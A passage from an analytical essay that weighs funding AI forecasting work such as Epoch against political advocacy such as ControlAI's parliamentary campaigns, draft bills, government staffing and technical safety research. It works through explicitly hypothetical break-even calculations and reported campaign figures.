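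A grantmaker who partly sided with Abramovitch thought the dispute treated several kinds of work as one. Making forecasts slightly more precise is probably not worth paying for, because no important institution would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. Getting institutions to make forecasts may be more useful, since their staff have to ask precise questions and make their disagreements explicit. But another participant had seen companies ignore very accurate forecasts because acting on them would have required a manager to admit a mistake or give up some control.

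### How much private evidence counts

Both sides have a stake in the answer. Rosenberg's organisation depends on this funding. Abramovitch works at Mechanize, the automation startup that former Epoch staff founded, and spends much of his free time on animal welfare, which competes for some of the same donations.

Claims of confidential influence deserve some weight, because companies and security agencies often can't discuss their decisions. But an organisation with little influence could sincerely make similar claims, since people usually thank their advisers. If 90% of effective organisations and 60% of ineffective ones would report important confidential influence, then by Bayes' rule a donor who gave an organisation a 50% chance of being effective should raise that to only 60% after such a report.

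Rosenberg says the institute has shown its funders the details and let them judge the value. That is better evidence, although funders may want to believe they chose well. An independent reviewer who agreed to keep the details secret could provide stronger evidence by asking the officials and executives what they had planned before they saw the forecast, then publishing how many changed their plans and whether the changes seemed wise.

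Epoch's most informative public testimonial from a user comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI governance grants at its biggest funder, Coefficient Giving. He says that AI timelines are a key question for the funder's strategy and that the funder has often used numbers from Epoch's reports in its estimates. He does not identify a grant that would have gone elsewhere without those reports.

### A break-even calculation

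A simple formula gives the yearly benefit of an organisation like Epoch:

expected benefit = chance of changing an important decision × share that would not have happened anyway × value of the change

Suppose Epoch has a 10% chance each year of helping to change an important decision, and a 30% chance that the change would not have happened without it. Suppose also that the change is worth $1 billion, which is the value of lowering the chance of a $100 trillion global catastrophe by one in 100,000. The expected benefit is then $30 million a year, six times Epoch's costs. Epoch would break even if the change were worth $167 million.

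Except for the cost, these figures are invented. The table changes one of them at a time and keeps the others the same.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $5 million | $4 million to $6 million | 7.5 to 5 |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 30% | 10% to 60% | 2 to 12 |
| Chance of changing an important decision | 10% | 2% to 50% | 1.2 to 30 |
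| Value of the change | $1 billion | $10 million to $100 billion | 0.06 to 600 |

The value of the change matters most by far, because nobody knows it to within a factor of a thousand. Halving Epoch's costs would only double the benefit per dollar, so finding out which decisions affect the chance of catastrophe would help much more.

The value can also be negative. The advice to raise the EU's compute threshold might have exempted some of the most capable models from the law. If harmful changes are as large as helpful ones, at least 58% of the changes must be helpful for Epoch to break even in this example.

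Abramovitch distrusts calculations that multiply a small chance by a large number, because people are bad at estimating small chances. In the same debate, an economist who runs a forecasting platform suggested tracking spending instead. A funder could record which of its programmes use forecasts, how much those programmes spend and how much difference the forecasts make. Suppose a funder spends $500 million a year on AI safety, and better timelines inform a fifth of that spending and make it 5% more effective. The gain is $5 million a year, enough to cover Epoch's yearly costs. All three inputs are much easier to check than the chance of preventing a catastrophe.

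With stakes this high, though, almost any work that slightly reduces the risk beats doing nothing. The harder comparison is with other safety work.

### Telling lawmakers what to do

ControlAI's staff also inform politicians, explaining why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, but they then ask each politician to publicly support binding regulation. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 British politicians had signed ControlAI's statement by May 5, 2026, sixteen months after it started contacting them. Of these, 93 sat in the Westminster Parliament and the rest in devolved legislatures. The campaign had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. It had roughly three full-time staff, so it gained about 31 signatures per staff member per year.

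lgonza concludes that few British campaigns have recruited politicians so quickly. Zero Hour, for example, took about five and a half years to win 246 supporters for a climate and nature bill, on a subject Parliament already took seriously. lgonza belongs to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and the campaigns asked politicians for very different things. The comparison also stops at signatures. Friends of the Earth, with at least 120 staff, got 412 MPs to sign a motion in three and a half years, but its greater success was the Climate Change Act that followed.

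ControlAI has since drafted a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it, but the government said the bill was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills, which individual members introduce without government support, very rarely become law.

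So the briefings apparently persuaded many politicians without changing the policy. One reason may be that most of those politicians were not ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI, by lgonza's count, and ControlAI had about one. The government was also struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

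The approach doesn't need many people. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) describes running ControlAI's Canadian campaign alone. Ishual briefed more than 135 lawmakers, and more than 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support the campaign's statement. Before that, Ishual was a senior safety scientist in the research group of Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report. Running the campaign therefore meant giving up the technical research that Ishual would otherwise have done.

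ControlAI wants to grow a lot. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that it would have about a 10% chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence with $50 million a year, and about a 30% chance with $500 million. They say they produced these numbers "mostly by gut feeling" after considering six barriers, such as the need to make the issue a top public concern in several major countries.

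Readers objected in the discussion of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, and one asked why the higher estimate was 30% and not 3% or 0.3%. The overall chance depends heavily on the chance of passing each of the six barriers. A 30% chance of passing all six requires an average of 82% at each one, while an average of 56% gives 3% and an average of 38% gives 0.3%. Few people could confidently say which average is right for a campaign that nobody has tried.

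The choice between Epoch and ControlAI depends heavily on such guesses. Suppose a ban would take three years of spending at $50 million a year and would lower the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points. If ControlAI has a 10% chance of success and results are proportional to spending, every $5 million lowers the risk by about 0.017 points. For Epoch to do as well under the earlier assumptions, the decision it helps to change would have to lower the risk by 0.56 points. If ControlAI's chance is 0.3% instead, that decision would only have to lower the risk by 0.017 points. A reduction of 0.56 points would take something like a major treaty, but a well-designed national law might achieve 0.017.

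Advocacy can also backfire. One participant argued that early warnings about AI had led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that governments that learn how powerful AI could become may race to build it. A ControlAI author replied that in a democracy many people share decisions, which favours caution if those people understand the danger. Neutral charts carry the same risk and may be more likely to backfire, because they show AI's growing power without explaining why it might be dangerous.

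Some advocacy groups have had trouble raising money. Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, wrote that it would have to close within 30 days because traditional donors would not fund its lobbying of Congress for strong safety laws. PauseAI, an international campaign for a pause, has published a plan for €600,000 in funding that includes hiring a campaign director and a press director. If donors neglected these groups, rather than correctly judging them a poor investment, the next dollar would do more good there than at a well-funded research organisation.

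### Drafting, staffing and technical research

Some people who respect AI forecasters still think those forecasters should spend more time preparing plans for a sudden shift in political will. The record in AI policy supports this, since governments facing a shock have tended to use whatever was ready. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025) has drafted an international agreement to address the danger of superintelligence. It set a $6 million fundraising target, slightly more than Epoch spent in 2025, to support its wider efforts to warn people in 2026.

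The US needs new draft AI bills less than it did a year ago. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals in Congress, each of which would set up a regulator that could block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government's AI testing body enforce limits on how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow.

A limit like that requires a measure of capability that regulators can defend in court, and no current index meets that standard. Even METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent speed-up varied widely with the method. Most of the act's provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed, so researchers would have about that long to agree on a better measure. Because this kind of law depends on both measurement and drafting, a donor who funds only one may achieve little.

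Staffing governments with experts addresses a different weakness. If the European Commission's 36-person evaluation unit could hire as many people as Epoch employs, it would grow by 58%, and the new staff would have legal powers that Epoch's analysts lack. Donors usually can't pay for regulators directly, and shouldn't be able to choose them, but they can fund fellowships that place specialists in government offices, like those run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service in the US.

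The UK AI Security Institute shows the limits of expertise without authority, because it can tell ministers what a model can do, but they still have to decide how to respond. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) says the institute keeps Britain in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful AI agents, but is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

Technical safety research can work without persuading any politician. A better way to detect deception in an AI model helps as soon as a developer uses it. It also gives governments more options, since a law can only require safeguards that exist. But companies may not adopt the research, and some of it makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development.

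Differences in staff costs probably won't settle the comparison. Forethought, which does strategic research on advanced AI, budgeted $4.1 million for about 13 staff in 2026, or $317,000 each (*2025 Fundraiser*). That is about a third more than Epoch's figure, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about what the work achieves.

For an individual, fit probably matters more than the average value of each field. Someone who is good at estimating the size of data centres may be mediocre at designing experiments on neural networks, and the reverse is just as likely. The two fields also help each other. Adam Kaufman, a technical researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, made flash cards from Epoch's statistics and uses the numbers for quick estimates.

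### Neutrality and trust

Campaigners can't easily win the trust that Washington insiders have in Epoch. A legislator who opposes new AI rules has little reason to meet a group that wants to ban superintelligence, but might accept a count of large data centres from a group that takes no position on those rules. Epoch would probably lose some of that trust if it endorsed a bill. Its contracts with AI companies and its investments in AI shares already give critics a reason to question its independence.

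However, an official who learns from neutral data that AI is advancing quickly still needs to know what to do about it. ControlAI makes one clear request of its audience, and about half agree to it. No experiment has compared neutral data with advocacy on AI risk, so it's unclear how many officials would have acted after seeing only the data.

Researchers can offer guidance without becoming campaigners. At an event in Parliament in 2026, a team from Oxford gave politicians recommendations on Britain's access to frontier AI in briefings of under five minutes. Wymes (2026) writes in *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* that the team had prepared for months, but few of the conversations followed its script. Politicians evidently wanted to ask their own questions, which they can't do with a published chart.

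Epoch could also stay neutral about policy goals and still explain specifically how to reach them. It could tell one official which threshold would cover only the ten largest developers, and tell another which would cover every company able to train a dangerous model. Rosenberg has found that decision-makers often find forecasts of this kind most useful, such as how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted hacking.

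### What the next dollar adds

In January 2026, Epoch said it was trying to raise $3 million and could make good use of another $10 million. Coefficient Giving's October grant of $22.7 million was larger than both sums combined and would cover more than four years of spending at the 2025 rate, though Epoch may plan to grow. Another donation to its general budget would probably add much less than one did in 2022, when few others were doing this work.

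Readers of general reports on AI progress also have more alternatives now. Epoch counted 107 notable mentions of its work in the media and reports in 2025. The House of Commons Library, which does research for MPs, published an introduction to the subject in October 2026 (Rough, *AI safety*, 2026). MPs who want the basics can now get them from a trusted in-house source, so one more general report on AI progress is unlikely to change many decisions.

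Good forecasts may also be getting easier to obtain without human forecasters. Rosenberg expected AI to make them more than 100 times cheaper and to let officials ask questions about confidential documents. Donors would then have less reason to pay for large panels of forecasters and more reason to pay for people who know which questions ministers will soon have to answer.

Work on the remaining, more specific gaps has a better case for funding than another chart for the general public, because each project has a plausible user and could change a decision. Epoch wants to extend its satellite tracking of large data centres to China and other countries, which could correct exaggerated fears about a rival and would be essential for checking an international agreement. It also wants to test the best freely downloadable models more consistently, since nobody can recall one after its release. Regulators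 need measures of progress inside AI companies that they could use to enforce a limit.
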